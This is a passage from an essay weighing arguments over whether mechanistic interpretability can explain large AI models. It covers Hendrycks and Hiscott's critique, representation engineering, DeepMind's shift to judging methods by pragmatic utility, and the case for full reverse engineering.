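Some critics think even approximate explanations of large models are out of reach. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation were possible, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

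They prefer to treat models like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. Their alternative, representation engineering, uses patterns across many neurons to detect or change traits such as honesty. They note that a model often behaves much the same after losing a whole layer, and infer that the organisation of the components matters more than any single one.

The last point does not count against mechanisms, which by definition include organisation. The argument about size is a strong one against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, which hardly anyone needs to do. The curve circuit has about 50,000 weights, and its discoverers described what it does in a few sentences. A million explanations of one kilobyte each would total a gigabyte, a thousandth of a terabyte. No one would read them all, but people could look up the ones they needed, as they do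 with the literature on the human body.

A year earlier, Kästner and Crook made a similar reply to the worry about complexity. They argue that nobody has to inspect GPT-3's 175 billion weights one at a time, because the same patterns recur. Many neurons in InceptionV1, for instance, do the same job at different angles. They add that software can do part of the work, and that an explanation can be useful without describing the weights. They also expect findings about one language model to carry over to others, so that researchers needn't start again with each release. These arguments are plausible, but they defend something more modest than the understanding of whole systems that Kästner and Crook ask for elsewhere in the paper.

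The critics' best argument, made by Hendrycks and Hiscott, is that much of a model's complexity handles exceptions that no simple rule covers. They say a short explanation leaves out exactly these exceptions, which are often where the danger lies. Later evidence supports them. For example, Wang's circuit failed to reproduce most of GPT-2's mistakes. But representation engineering has the same weakness. A pattern that stands for honesty in most conversations may fail in an unusual one, and a top-down method is no better than a circuit for predicting such failures.

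### Useful tools or full understanding

Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge the field by its results, and say it has produced almost none in more than a decade. They describe a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They also report that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

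DeepMind's team now judges interpretability by whether it helps with tasks like this. *Evaluating Explanations* calls this pragmatic utility and treats it as one kind of fruitfulness. The test is attractive because everyone can see when a method fails it. Without such a test, researchers could study an autoencoder's features for years and never find out that a method using much less compute did the job better.

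A method that loses to a baseline is a poor detector, but its description of the model may still be true. A falling barometer is an excellent sign of a storm but doesn't explain it. Likewise, a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples may detect harmful requests better than a correct account of how the model recognises them, because the classifier only has to find a signal that goes along with harm.

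Some people still aim at full reverse engineering. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that something like an MRI scan for AI might be possible within five to ten years. Work on individual neurons in 2026 has given this side better evidence than it had then, especially the finding that most neurons in some models seem to have one main function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the project depends on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new cases, but it does not cover answers that a network has memorised. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider the principle an assumption that nobody has justified, and for large models that is still a fair description.

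The strongest reason to keep trying for a full account of a model is that a test of usefulness needs a task, and nobody can design one for a kind of failure that no one has thought of. DeepMind could compare methods for detecting harmful intent because people already knew what harmful requests look like and had examples. A full account might reveal an unknown kind of failure, just as studying CLIP's neurons revealed why labels make it misclassify images, but only if the account includes mechanisms that hardly ever affect the output.
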